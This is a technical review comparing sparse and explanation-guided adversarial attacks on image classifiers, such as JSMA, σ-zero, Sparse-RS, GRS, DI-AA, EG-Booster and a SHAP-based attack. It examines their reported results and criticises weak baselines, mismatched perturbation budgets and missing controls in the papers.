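Every attack succeeded on all images, except that JSMA before the softmax missed 2% of the digits for the hardest target. At the same success rate and on the same networks, JSMA needed about three times as many pixels as the other attack on MNIST, and four to eight times as many on CIFAR-10 for a random target. Both attacks had full access to the networks, and an attack counted as successful no matter how many pixels it changed. JSMA's average of 180 pixels is well above the 112 that Papernot and colleagues had allowed.

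The comparison is cleaner on MNIST, where images are greyscale, because JSMA counts each colour channel of a pixel separately while Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels. They say they used both ways of counting for this comparison. On ImageNet, JSMA would have to search tens of billions of pixel pairs per round, so they recorded its success rate as 0%. That figure reflects the computation required and doesn't measure how good JSMA's choices would have been. Their own attack always succeeded on ImageNet, changing 48 pixels on average when any wrong class would do.

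Pruning does better because it can remove pixels that later choices have made redundant. Suppose an attack has to reduce the correct class's lead by 1.0. Pixel A alone reduces it by 0.6, and pixels B and C by 0.5 each. B and C act independently, so together they reach 1.0. A's effect partly overlaps with both of theirs, so A with either one gives only 0.85, and all three give 1.1. A greedy attack takes A first, then B, and then needs C too, for a total of three pixels. If an attack instead starts with all three, removing A lowers the total by only 0.1, so it can drop A and succeed with two. JSMA's pairs don't solve this problem, because α and β add up separate derivatives and so miss any overlap between the two pixels.

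Carlini and Wagner's attack can also give a pixel any value and readjusts all the values after every removal, while JSMA only turns pixels fully on. It has a better objective too. JSMA gives every wrong class equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's score by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's score by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner did not compare adding pixels with pruning them while keeping everything else equal, and their attack took 2 to 10 times as long as their optimised JSMA. Extra time would hardly have helped JSMA, though, because it stops at its first success and never revises a choice.

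Both attacks used gradients to choose pixels, so the result does not count against saliency. The better attack used them to score pixels it had already changed. Its score rᵢ multiplies a gradient by a feature's distance from a reference value, which is a common kind of attribution. Here the reference is the original image, and the score explains the attack's own success. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of the change alone, the final L0 was 1.5 times higher. This small control within the attack suggests that the gradient helped.

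### Gradients and random search at equal k

These results are outdated, as current L0 attacks are much stronger. Researchers usually compare current attacks at a fixed number of allowed changes, k. The attacks differ mainly in how much they rely on the gradient.

*Sparse-RS* (2020) doesn't use a saliency map. It changes k pixels, swaps some of them for randomly chosen others with random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the attack's objective improves. It needs only the model's output scores. Sparse-PGD (sPGD) and the older PGD₀ are white-box attacks that adapt projected gradient descent to a pixel budget.

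σ-zero, also white-box, is a minimum-norm attack. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, get around the fact that L0 has no useful gradient by replacing the count with a smooth sum:

L0(δ) ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, so it counts almost fully. A change of 0.01 adds about 0.09. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of features, together with a loss that is zero once the model misclassifies the input. After each step, it resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which rises while the attack is succeeding and falls while it is failing. The threshold is essential because, without it, the smooth sum led the attack to change every feature a little. So σ-zero also optimises and prunes, but it does both at every step.

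Cinà and colleagues gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, since each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass. These are their success rates, in per cent, on a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had hardened against L∞ attacks:

| Attack | Uses gradients | k = 24 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | Yes | 38.18 | 59.67 | 87.19 |
| sPGD, better of two versions | Yes | 66.37 | 91.07 | 99.75 |
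| Sparse-RS | No | 72.51 | 86.59 | 94.28 |
| σ-zero | Yes | 77.08 | 95.33 | 99.95 |

σ-zero came first in 17 of the 18 settings in their main fixed-budget comparison. At k = 24, random search beat both versions of sPGD, which had the gradient. An image that the model already gets wrong needs no changes under their definition, so the rates may be slightly higher than true evasion rates.

The later *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) ranks the attacks differently. It introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) and tests it against the same competing methods, with 10,000 steps or queries each. The next table shows the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The second CIFAR-10 network was trained on sPGD attacks.

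| Attack | CIFAR-10, robust under L∞, k = 20 | CIFAR-10, trained on sPGD, k = 20 | ImageNet, ordinary network, k = 50 | ImageNet, robust transformer, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 49.3 | 83.3 | 42.2 | 58.6 |
| PGD₀ | 23.7 | 85.1 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| σ-zero | 23.3 | 85.8 | 5.7 | 37.2 |
| sPGD, better of two versions | 9.4 | 80.5 | 3.7 | 30.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 7.2 | 61.4 | 5.3 | 40.3 |
| GRS | 4.6 | 58.0 | 3.3 | 26.4 |

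On the ImageNet transformer σ-zero still beat Sparse-RS, and on the ordinary ImageNet network it was only 0.4 points behind. On both CIFAR-10 networks in this table it lost by 16 points or more, although it had beaten Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10 in the paper by Cinà and colleagues. The two papers define k differently. Cinà and colleagues count input values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 (three colour channels for each of 1,024 pixels). The 2026 comparison counts whole pixels, so changing all three channels of a pixel uses no more of the budget than changing one. An attack that minimises the number of changed values may alter one channel in each of 20 pixels and so use up a 20-pixel budget with a third of the changes it could have made. Sparse-RS also had five times as many queries in the 2026 comparison as in the earlier paper. These two differences probably explain much of the reversal on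 CIFAR-10, but neither paper separates their effects.

GreedyPixel is the closest modern relative of JSMA. It ranks the pixels once, by gradient saliency on the original image, and then sets them one at a time in that order. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from a public robustness benchmark, it left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't rank pixels, left 6% to 18%. The two attacks differ in more than pixel order, so not all of this gap is due to the ranking. Still, a saliency map that is never updated is not enough to beat a competent random search.

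### How far to trust the ranking

GRS starts with k random pixels, as Sparse-RS does. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a swap. It is more likely to add pixels with a high predicted benefit to the changed set and to remove those that seem to contribute little. The sign of the gradient sets the new pixel's colour. GRS then runs the model and accepts the swap only if the loss improves. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

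This design allows a direct test of the ranking. On five CIFAR-10 settings, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* changed one component of an earlier version of GRS at a time and measured the share of images still classified correctly. Choosing the pixels at random raised that share by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, choosing the colours at random raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and removing the gradient altogether raised it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. In the final version, accepting every proposed swap raised it by 11.5 to 29.2 points. So using the gradient to rank pixels helped the attack, but less than using it to choose colours, and far less than checking each swap against the model.

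These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of using the gradient. By the paper's count, a GRS step takes three forward passes and a query of the gradient-free Sparse-RS takes one, so at 10,000 steps each, Sparse-RS used a third of the computation. The paper also compares GRS with a combination of Sparse-RS and two sPGD runs, which takes up to seven passes per step. GRS was significantly stronger than the combination in 8 of the 18 main settings and no more than one point weaker in 17.

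Random search does well because it checks every change and keeps only those that help, so even random guesses make progress. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and the attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of those are useful. In a simplified model where the effects of useful pixels add together, a search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. An attack that follows an uninformative gradient and accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

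Gradients can poorly predict the effect of an L0 attack because they give the slope at a pixel's current colour, while the attacker moves the pixel all the way to black or white. If λ is the fastest rate at which a pixel's gradient can change and C is its number of colour channels, the prediction may be wrong by up to λC/2. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing the top 0.1% of candidate pixels was predicted to lower the model's margin (the correct class's lead over the runner-up) by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

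The gradient was much better at judging which changed pixels to remove from the attack than which new pixels to add. On the five ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and real benefit was only 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add. For pixels to remove, it was 0.43 on the ordinary network and 0.63 to 0.65 on the four robust ones. The removal score is essentially Carlini and Wagner's rᵢ, while the addition score, like JSMA's, predicts which unchanged pixels are worth changing. The difference in correlation is a plausible reason why pruning beat greedy selection ten years earlier, although it was measured on different networks and with untargeted attacks.

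This pattern doesn't hold for every network. The correlation for removals was at most 0.25 on seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks, and both correlations were negative on the two networks trained on sPGD attacks. GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one of those two, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

### DI-AA: an explanation with an L2 penalty

*DI-AA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a white-box attack that replaces the gradient ranking with deep Taylor decomposition. This explanation method passes the correct class's score back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the input features. Each feature gets a relevance of zero or more, and the relevances add up to the score.

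The attack computes this map once, on the original input, and sorts the features from most to least relevant. It allows itself to change the first feature and runs up to T steps of gradient descent on

Z_y(x′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖₂

where Z_y is the score of the correct class before the softmax. The second term is the Lagrangian part: it turns a limit on the L2 distance into a penalty with weight c. If the model still answers correctly, the attack adds the next feature to the set and continues. It stops at the first misclassification, so the L2 penalty holds down the size of the changes while early stopping holds down their number.

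This adds features the way JSMA does, but it optimises their values instead of saturating them and does no pruning at the end. The map may also favour the wrong pixels for an attacker. Wang and colleagues prefer it to integrated gradients partly because it keeps relevance around the digit and out of the background. But JSMA did much better by brightening pixels than by darkening them, and most of the room for brightening is in the black background.

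They compared DI-AA with PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack, their own earlier attack based on integrated gradients (IWA), and AutoAttack, an ensemble that serves as a standard test of robustness, among others. These are the average perturbation sizes on ordinary networks, where each attack succeeded on more than 98% of inputs, apart from PGD's 93% on MNIST:

| Attack | MNIST, L0 | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L0 | CIFAR-10, L2 |
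|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 100 | 3.14 | 486 | 1.57 |
| IWA | 44 | 10.72 | 182 | 10.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 757 | 1.13 | 3,072 | 0.14 |
| AutoAttack | 728 | 5.42 | 3,066 | 1.32 |
| PGD | 479 | 6.26 | 3,053 | 15.3 |

The attacks did not share a common budget, and their perturbation norms differed. DI-AA and Carlini–Wagner search for small perturbations, while PGD and AutoAttack work within a fixed bound and do not try to use less of it. DI-AA's perturbation was therefore smaller than AutoAttack's on MNIST mostly because of the bound AutoAttack was given. PGD and AutoAttack also had different bounds. PGD moved each changed CIFAR-10 value by about 0.27 on average and AutoAttack by about 0.02, calculated by dividing the total change by the number of changed values.

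DI-AA falls between the attacks that minimise some measure of the perturbation. Carlini–Wagner's perturbations had an L2 norm 11 times smaller on CIFAR-10, and IWA changed fewer than half as many features on both datasets. The Carlini–Wagner attack was evidently the L2 version, since it changed nearly every pixel. Their L0 attack, which also combines L2 optimisation with a feature ranking, would have been the natural baseline. DI-AA needed 100 pixels to cause any misclassification of an MNIST digit, which also looks high beside the 32 that JSMA had needed to reach a chosen class, though the networks differed and DI-AA changed each pixel less.

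On NSL-KDD, a set of network-traffic records with 122 features, DI-AA succeeded every time and AutoAttack only 44.55% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to test attacks on more kinds of data. But PGD succeeded 70.91% of the time on the same network. Its average change per altered feature was 0.98, almost the full range from 0 to 1, while AutoAttack's was 0.31, so unequal bounds may account for much of the difference in success rates.

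They also report that DI-AA had the highest success rate against networks hardened with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100%, compared with 98.46% for AutoAttack and 99.99% for Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST the highest rate was 9.08%. DI-AA has no cap on its perturbation there, so its failure rate above 90% is due to its search. Cinà and colleagues used σ-zero to attack another TRADES-trained MNIST network, and it succeeded on 98% of the digits while changing at most 24 pixels in each.

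Wang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 adversarial examples on seven other robust networks. DI-AA lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack on five of them, but the two attacks' perturbations again differed in size. None of these tests replaces DI-AA's feature order with a control ranking, so none isolates the effect of the explanation.

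## EG-Booster, which adds explanations to existing attacks

EG-Booster takes the finished output of another attack, such as FGSM or PGD, and edits it feature by feature according to SHAP values. The unedited attack serves as the baseline, with the same nominal ε for both. Amich and Eshete took the idea from a case study in their *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021). They report that the edits raised the evasion rate in 17 of 18 tests and left it unchanged in the other. However, the largest gains came when the baseline attacks performed much worse than they should have.

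### How EG-Booster edits a perturbation

EG-Booster needs the original input x, the baseline attack's output x′, and the norm and bound ε that the baseline used. It computes SHAP values for the correct class once, on the original input, and uses only their signs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Go through the features with negative SHAP values and restore each one to its original value. If the baseline had fooled the model and restoring a feature would undo that, put the change back.
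2. Stop if the model misclassifies the result.
3. Otherwise, go through the features with positive SHAP values and add a random change to each, within the feature's allowed range. If the perturbation now exceeds ε, shrink the change until it fits, or go back to the baseline's value if it still doesn't fit after a set number of tries.
4. Stop as soon as the model misclassifies the input.

In one example, FGSM made a network misclassify a 9 as an 8, and EG-Booster kept the misclassification while changing 7% fewer pixels. In another, FGSM failed to make the network misclassify a 7, but EG-Booster's extra changes made the network classify it as a 9.

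Step 3 keeps every change that fits the budget, whether or not it lowers the score of the correct class. SHAP therefore determines which features change, but not in which direction.

Amich and Eshete say that restoring features first makes room for more useful changes, which is true under L2 but not under L∞. If an attack has used all of an L2 budget of 0.3 on changes of equal size, undoing half of them reduces the perturbation's length to 0.21. L∞ limits each feature's change separately, so undoing some changes makes no room for others.

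Leaving negative features alone can also be a mistake. Mollard and colleagues argue that an attacker should both weaken the regions that support the correct class and strengthen those that contradict it. Suppose a feature in a linear model has a weight of 2, a value of 0.3 and a mean of 0.5. Its SHAP value is −0.4, but lowering the feature to 0 would still reduce the score by 0.6. EG-Booster never adds such a change, and if the baseline attack made one, EG-Booster removes it unless the removal would make a successful attack fail.

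### Results on three networks

Amich and Eshete attacked two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST (98.32% accurate before any attack) and one for CIFAR-10 (86.41%). They also attacked a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 (92.36%) that had been trained on PGD attacks with an L2 bound of 0.5 to make it more robust. They used up to 10,000 test images for the small networks and up to 5,000 for the ResNet50, with fewer for some attacks.

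The seven baselines were FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), the basic iterative method (BIM), the momentum iterative method (MIM), HopSkipJump (HSJA) and SPSA. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM adds a running total of past gradients. HSJA uses only the labels that the model returns, and SPSA searches without gradients. The nominal bound was 0.3 throughout. The last column of the table gives the average change in the number of perturbed features, relative to the baseline.

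| Network | Baseline attack | Evasion rate alone (%) | With EG-Booster (%) | Gain (points) | Perturbed features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, L∞ | 28.20 | 89.71 | 61.51 | +14.44 |
| MNIST | BIM, L∞ | 49.92 | 89.08 | 39.16 | +14.47 |
| MNIST | MIM, L∞ | 41.34 | 79.08 | 37.74 | −5.49 |
| MNIST | PGD, L∞ | 55.09 | 88.69 | 33.60 | −4.39 |
| MNIST | C&W, L2 | 99.14 | 99.72 | 0.58 | −15.36 |
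| MNIST | PGD, L2 | 99.80 | 99.89 | 0.09 | −5.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | HSJA, L∞ | 14.04 | 28.87 | 14.83 | −36.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L2 | 22.46 | 31.12 | 8.66 | −48.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, L2 | 22.36 | 30.14 | 7.78 | −48.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, L∞ | 83.04 | 87.45 | 4.41 | −49.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ | 91.07 | 92.34 | 1.27 | −51.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, L2 | 99.22 | 99.22 | 0 | −52.16 |
| ResNet | SPSA, L∞ | 10.80 | 23.46 | 12.66 | −42.11 |
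| ResNet | PGD, L2 | 9.66 | 18.37 | 8.71 | −41.16 |
| ResNet | FGSM, L2 | 9.75 | 18.05 | 8.30 | −41.23 |
| ResNet | FGSM, L∞ | 73.27 | 74.73 | 1.46 | −45.04 |
| ResNet | C&W, L2 | 99.00 | 99.75 | 0.75 | −51.20 |
| ResNet | PGD, L∞ | 86.25 | 86.76 | 0.51 | −46.51 |

EG-Booster takes the baseline's norm and bound as inputs and checks every addition against them, so its gains don't come from larger changes. It also never loses an evasion that the baseline achieved. Amich and Eshete plot evasion curves for bounds from 0.1 to 0.7 and report improvements throughout that range. They say the method is meant to help defenders test a model before deploying it, and a defender has full access to the model and usually has time to run a slow attack.

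But a method that keeps every success and then makes further attempts on the failures can't do worse than its baseline, however poor its guidance is. The 17 improvements in 18 tests are therefore weak evidence that SHAP helps. The size of the gains is more informative, but it depends heavily on how weak the baseline was. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since PGD under L2 on MNIST left only 20 of 10,000 digits to improve on. FGSM left more than 7,000, which still needs explaining.

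### Baselines weaker than their budgets allow

The MNIST results contain a contradiction. The L2 length of a perturbation is at least as large as its largest single entry:

|δᵢ| ≤ √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) = ‖δ‖₂

Every perturbation with an L2 length of at most 0.3 therefore also satisfies an L∞ bound of 0.3. If PGD really fooled the network on 99.80% of digits within the L2 bound, the same 9,980 images also count as successes under L∞. The L∞ version of PGD found only 5,509. EG-Booster's best L∞ result, 89.71%, is also about ten points below the success rate the unguided L2 images would have.

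Either the L∞ attacks were badly tuned or the L2 attack used a larger bound than 0.3. Both are probably true.

Other results suggest that the L∞ attacks were weak. FGSM caused an 89.4% error rate on Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network at a smaller bound, 0.25. On a later convolutional network for MNIST, FGSM at 0.3 reduced accuracy to 6.4%. An iterated sign attack on another MNIST network always succeeded, and reaching the easiest wrong class took an average L∞ change of only 0.14. BIM and PGD at 0.3 should therefore have caused errors on nearly every digit, but they did so on only about half. Even with EG-Booster, FGSM did no better than it had done alone on other ordinary networks.

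The L2 success rate looks too high for such a small perturbation bound. On an ordinary MNIST network, the minimum-norm C&W attack needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 1.36, even for the easiest wrong class. Networks differ, but it is hard to believe that PGD needed less than 0.3 for 99.80% of digits.

The solver settings offer a possible explanation. Amich and Eshete list η = 0.5, η_min = 2.0 and 100 iterations for PGD. The same values appear in *Evasion Attacks against Neural Networks on MNIST dataset*, a tutorial for SecML, the Python library that supplied their MNIST network. The tutorial uses them with an L2 bound of 3.0, ten times the bound in the table. With that bound, PGD cut a network's accuracy on ten digits from 100% to 10%. If Amich and Eshete also used the tutorial's bound, a success rate of 99.80% would be unsurprising. This is a guess based on the matching values,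 and the published settings can't confirm it.

Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls* defines η as the finest resolution of the solver's search and η_min as its initial step. Both values exceed a bound of 0.3. The solver can still work because it redirects steps that would leave the budget, but the settings suit a larger budget. The solver also accepts only L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L2 bounds, so the L∞ results must have come from other code, for which Amich and Eshete list no separate step size or number of steps.

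The CIFAR-10 results have similar problems. Under L2, PGD beat a single FGSM step by 0.10 points on the ordinary network and did slightly worse than FGSM on the ResNet. C&W reached 99.00% on the ResNet, while PGD reached 9.66% at the same nominal bound of 0.3, which is smaller than the bound the network was trained to resist. C&W exceeds 0.3 whenever a successful attack requires it, unless someone discards the longer perturbations. Amich and Eshete give no settings for C&W, but larger perturbations are the most likely reason for the gap.

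The weakest baseline on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network may have done almost nothing. Amich and Eshete define the evasion rate relative to the whole test set. The network gets 13.59% of those images wrong without any attack, so newly fooled images could make up at most 86.41% of the set. Several reported rates are higher than that, which suggests that they include the original errors. HSJA's 14.04% would then be less than half a point above no attack at all. (The denominators aren't certain. FGSM's 9.75% of 5,000 images on the ResNet, for example, would be 487.5 images.)

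If so, the HSJA row is the table's closest test of EG-Booster alone. With almost no help from HSJA, EG-Booster reached 28.87%, whereas FGSM reached 83.04% in one step under the same L∞ bound.

### Why SHAP's signs work better on MNIST

The random changes in step 3 are less random on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white. In a linear model, the SHAP value is wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ). If a fully white pixel has a positive SHAP value, its weight is positive, so the attacker should darken it. If a fully black pixel has a positive SHAP value, its weight is negative, so the attacker should brighten it. Each pixel can only change in the direction the attacker wants, so a random change works as well as a chosen one.

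But FGSM would move these same pixels in the same directions. In a linear model with black-and-white inputs, EG-Booster can at best match what FGSM does with its full budget. The large gains on MNIST may therefore come from using budget that the baselines had left unused. FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged only if its gradient is zero or the pixel is already at the limit in the direction it should move. Amich and Eshete found that the CIFAR-10 baselines had already changed many of the positive features, leaving EG-Booster less to add than on MNIST. This is consistent with the MNIST baselines not having used their whole budget, although real networks aren't linear and can have many zero gradients.

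Most values in a colour photograph lie between the two limits. A random change can raise or lower these values, and the sign of the SHAP value doesn't show which direction helps the attack. This may partly explain the smaller gains on CIFAR-10.

### What 0.3 means on CIFAR-10

The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. A bound of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large and lets an attacker change every colour value by about 77 of 255 levels. An iterated sign attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached a random target class on each of 1,000 images with an average L∞ change of 0.014. At 0.3, PGD should have left EG-Booster nothing to improve, but it failed on 893 of 10,000 images. EG-Booster turned 127 of those failures into successes.

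Under L2, 0.3 is a very small budget. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 length of 0.3 moves each value by about 0.005, or 1.4 levels. An L∞ bound of 0.3 permits an L2 length of up to 16.6, 55 times as long. The two budgets are therefore very different, although Amich and Eshete present improvements at "the same perturbation bound value" as evidence that their method works under any norm. The L∞ results are for changes that anyone could see, and none of the CIFAR-10 tests uses the standard bound.

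The upper end of their evasion curves has the opposite problem on MNIST, where they used L∞. With a bound of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The network gives all those squares the same label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten. A comparison of attacks at 0.5 to 0.7 mostly measures whether the attacks find this solution.

### Two missing controls

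Amich and Eshete compare an attack with the same attack plus EG-Booster, so the difference in results reflects everything EG-Booster does. Besides using SHAP, it makes random changes, tests the model repeatedly and stops at the first success. A control for SHAP would keep those steps but replace the SHAP signs with random ones in the same proportions. If this control raised FGSM on MNIST from 28% to 85%, SHAP would account for only the remaining five points of EG-Booster's gain.

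A second version would take the signs from the gradient, marking a pixel as worth changing if it can still move in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient would also determine the direction of the change, which step 3 picks at random. Without these two versions, we can't tell whether the gains come from SHAP, from any sensible ranking, or from the extra attempts.

The other missing control is an unguided attack with the same extra computation. EG-Booster may query the model after each feature it edits, so it can use up to 784 queries on an MNIST digit and 3,072 on a CIFAR-10 image, not counting the SHAP calculation or any repeats. If a gradient step takes as much computation as two queries, 3,072 queries are equivalent to about 1,500 more steps of PGD, or 15 restarts of 100 steps each, whereas MIM had only 10 steps in total.

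On a Tesla K80 graphics card, EG-Booster averaged 0.55 seconds per image on MNIST, 27 seconds on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds on the ResNet. At 27 seconds each, 10,000 images take 75 hours. Amich and Eshete call this efficient, but they don't report how well PGD does when given the same computing time.

In the black-box comparisons, the boosted and unboosted attacks also have unequal access to the target model. Amich and Eshete state that SHAP has no access to that model, but the version they used, DeepExplainer, takes the network as an input, as SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* shows. HSJA needs only labels on its own, but needs the network when combined with EG-Booster. An attacker who has the network could run PGD instead, which reached 91.07% on the same images, compared with 28.87% for the boosted HSJA.

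### Fewer changed features under an L∞ bound

Amich and Eshete present the smaller number of changed features as a second advantage. It would be one under an L0 budget, but it doesn't shrink the perturbation under L∞, since the largest remaining change is normally still ε. The changes that EG-Booster undoes may also have been pushing the image further from the correct class. If so, undoing them brings the image closer to being classified correctly again and may make it less likely to fool a second model.

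Under L2, restoring features shortens the perturbation, but the number of features restored doesn't show by how much. Undoing a thousand tiny changes may shorten it less than undoing one large change. The published results don't include a table of L2 lengths before and after restoration, which would show the reduction.

Much of the reported reduction also comes from attacks that failed. When the baseline hasn't fooled the model, EG-Booster restores every negative feature, because there is no successful attack to preserve. PGD under L2 failed on about 90% of the ResNet images, so the average reduction of 41.16% there comes mostly from unsuccessful attacks. EG-Booster still failed on about 82% of the images. The C&W results are better evidence, since nearly all of those attacks had succeeded. On CIFAR-10, EG-Booster removed about half of C&W's changes without making any successful attack fail,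 although removing changes at random might have had a similar result.

### Stability across runs, and replication

Explanation methods that rely on sampling can give different results each time they run. Amich and Eshete wanted to check that EG-Booster doesn't inherit this problem, so they defined a measure called k-stability. They run the attack k times and compare the final predictions of every pair of runs:

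k-stability = 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ s(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

Here s(i, j) is the number of images that received the same label in runs i and j, and dividing it by the total number of images gives the similarity as a percentage. If the model reads four digits as 3, 8, 5 and 1 in the first run and as 3, 8, 6 and 1 in the second, the similarity is 75%.

On 1,000 images, EG-Booster was almost 100% stable across up to ten runs. SHAP was less stable by a different measure, the overlap between the ten highest-ranked features in each pair of runs. Amich and Eshete attribute the difference to EG-Booster using only the signs of the SHAP values, which seldom change between runs. That is plausible, but the two measures aren't comparable, because SHAP's ranking can change completely without affecting the predicted label.

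High k-stability doesn't show that the signs are useful. An attack that failed on every image in every run would also score 100%. EG-Booster keeps all of the baseline's successes, which makes agreement between runs more likely whatever the explanation contributes. Near-perfect agreement is also odd for a procedure that adds random changes, and it suggests that few outcomes depended on the exact values of those changes.

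Amich and Eshete published EG-Booster at CODASPY, an ACM conference on data and application security, and made their code public. The repository's instructions cover only the CIFAR-10 experiments, but the gains that most need checking are on MNIST. There seems to be no independent replication. A useful rerun on MNIST would need an L∞ bound well below 0.3, because a competent baseline attack at 0.3 leaves almost no room for improvement.

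## The SHAP attack and FGSM, with budgets matched by eye

EG-Booster and its baselines had the same nominal ε, but Mollard and colleagues compared their own guided attack, the "SHAP attack", with FGSM without a common bound. They adjusted each attack until its changes were barely visible and then counted misclassifications. The SHAP attack caused more of them on three of four datasets.

### The butterfly pattern and the update rule

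Mollard and colleagues first plotted SHAP values against pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, for hundreds of images at once, treating each colour channel as a separate pixel. Very dark and very bright pixels had SHAP values spread widely above and below zero, while pixels in between had SHAP values close to zero. The plot looks like a butterfly whose wings meet at about 0.4 for animal faces and at 0.3 or lower for MNIST.

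A linear model would produce the same pattern. Its SHAP values are wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), so each pixel's values, plotted against its brightness, lie on a straight line that crosses zero at the pixel's mean. Thousands of these lines with different slopes form a butterfly shape centred on the typical brightness, which is low for MNIST. The pattern therefore doesn't show that mid-range pixels are useless to an attacker, since a pixel at its mean can still have a large weight.

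The attack computes the SHAP values φ once. It then changes only pixels that have a strong attribution and are close to black or white:

x′ = x − ε · |φ| if x ≥ 1 − h and |φ| ≥ v

x′ = x + ε · |φ| if x ≤ h and |φ| ≥ v

The threshold v excludes weak attributions, and h excludes mid-range pixels. Mollard and colleagues recommend v = 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the SHAP values, and h between 0.2 and 0.3. They suggest starting with ε = 1/(20σ).

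This formula contradicts their description, in which the attack moves pixels with positive SHAP values towards the neutral region and pixels with negative ones towards 0 or 1. As printed, the formula moves every selected pixel towards the middle. For example, a pixel at 0.9 with a SHAP value of −3σ should get brighter according to the description, but the formula darkens it to 0.75. Removing the absolute-value bars from the two steps makes the formula match the description, so the bars are probably a misprint.

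In a linear model, the described version moves its selected pixels in the same direction as FGSM. EG-Booster's additions do the same on black and white pixels, provided that each pixel's mean lies between h and 1 − h. SHAP adds only the choice of pixels and the size of each step.

### Results on four datasets

The networks ranged from small ones with about 76,000 parameters, used for the animal and human faces, to EfficientNetB7, which has more than 66 million and was used for the cats and dogs.

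| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | FGSM misclassifications | FGSM's ε | SHAP attack misclassifications | SHAP attack's ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 99.5% | 52% | 0.2 | 73% | 50 |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 98% | 0.01 | 89% | 80 |
| MNIST | 99% | 34% | 0.2 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Human faces | 97% | 69% | 0.2 | 98% | 60 |

These results show that a single SHAP map, never updated, holds enough information to fool quite different networks. The two-class datasets provide the strongest evidence. Making every image unreadable would cause about 50% errors on cats and dogs or on male and female faces, so the SHAP attack's 89% and 98% must come from well-directed changes. The evidence from the animal faces is weaker, because with three classes unreadable images would cause about 67% errors, only slightly below the attack's 73%.

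Whether the SHAP attack is better than FGSM is a separate question, and it depends on how much each attack changed the images.

### What the two values of ε measure

FGSM's ε of 0.2 can't be meaningfully compared with the SHAP attack's ε of 50 because they have different units. FGSM's ε is a change in brightness, so 0.2 moves every pixel by a fifth of the full range. The SHAP attack's ε is a change in brightness per unit of SHAP value, so its effect depends on how the network's scores are scaled. If the scores were percentages instead of fractions, the SHAP values would be 100 times larger, and an ε of 0.5 would produce the same images that 50 produced before.

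At the recommended setting of ε = 1/(20σ), a pixel with attribution φ moves by |φ|/(20σ). A pixel just above the 2σ threshold moves by 0.1, and one with an attribution above 4σ moves by more than FGSM's 0.2, unless it reaches black or white first. SHAP maps usually have a few very strong values, so the SHAP attack probably made larger L∞ changes than FGSM on every dataset.

Under L2 the opposite is likely. If the SHAP values average about zero, the squared changes sum to at most ε²Nσ² = N/400 for an image with N values. The SHAP attack's L2 length is then at most 0.05√N, whereas FGSM's can reach ε√N.

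| Dataset | Values per image | FGSM, largest possible L2 | SHAP attack, largest possible L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 12,288 | 22.2 | 5.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 76,800 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| MNIST | 784 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Human faces | 12,288 | 22.2 | 5.5 |

Mollard and colleagues call their formula for ε a starting point, so they may have used a different ε. If they stayed close to the formula, the SHAP attack caused more errors than FGSM on three datasets with perhaps a quarter of the L2 length. It also changed far fewer pixels, because at most a quarter of the values can lie 2σ or more from their average. That would be an advantage over FGSM under L2 and L0. On cats and dogs, FGSM caused more errors while changing each pixel by 0.01, a tenth of the smallest step that the SHAP attack would normally take.

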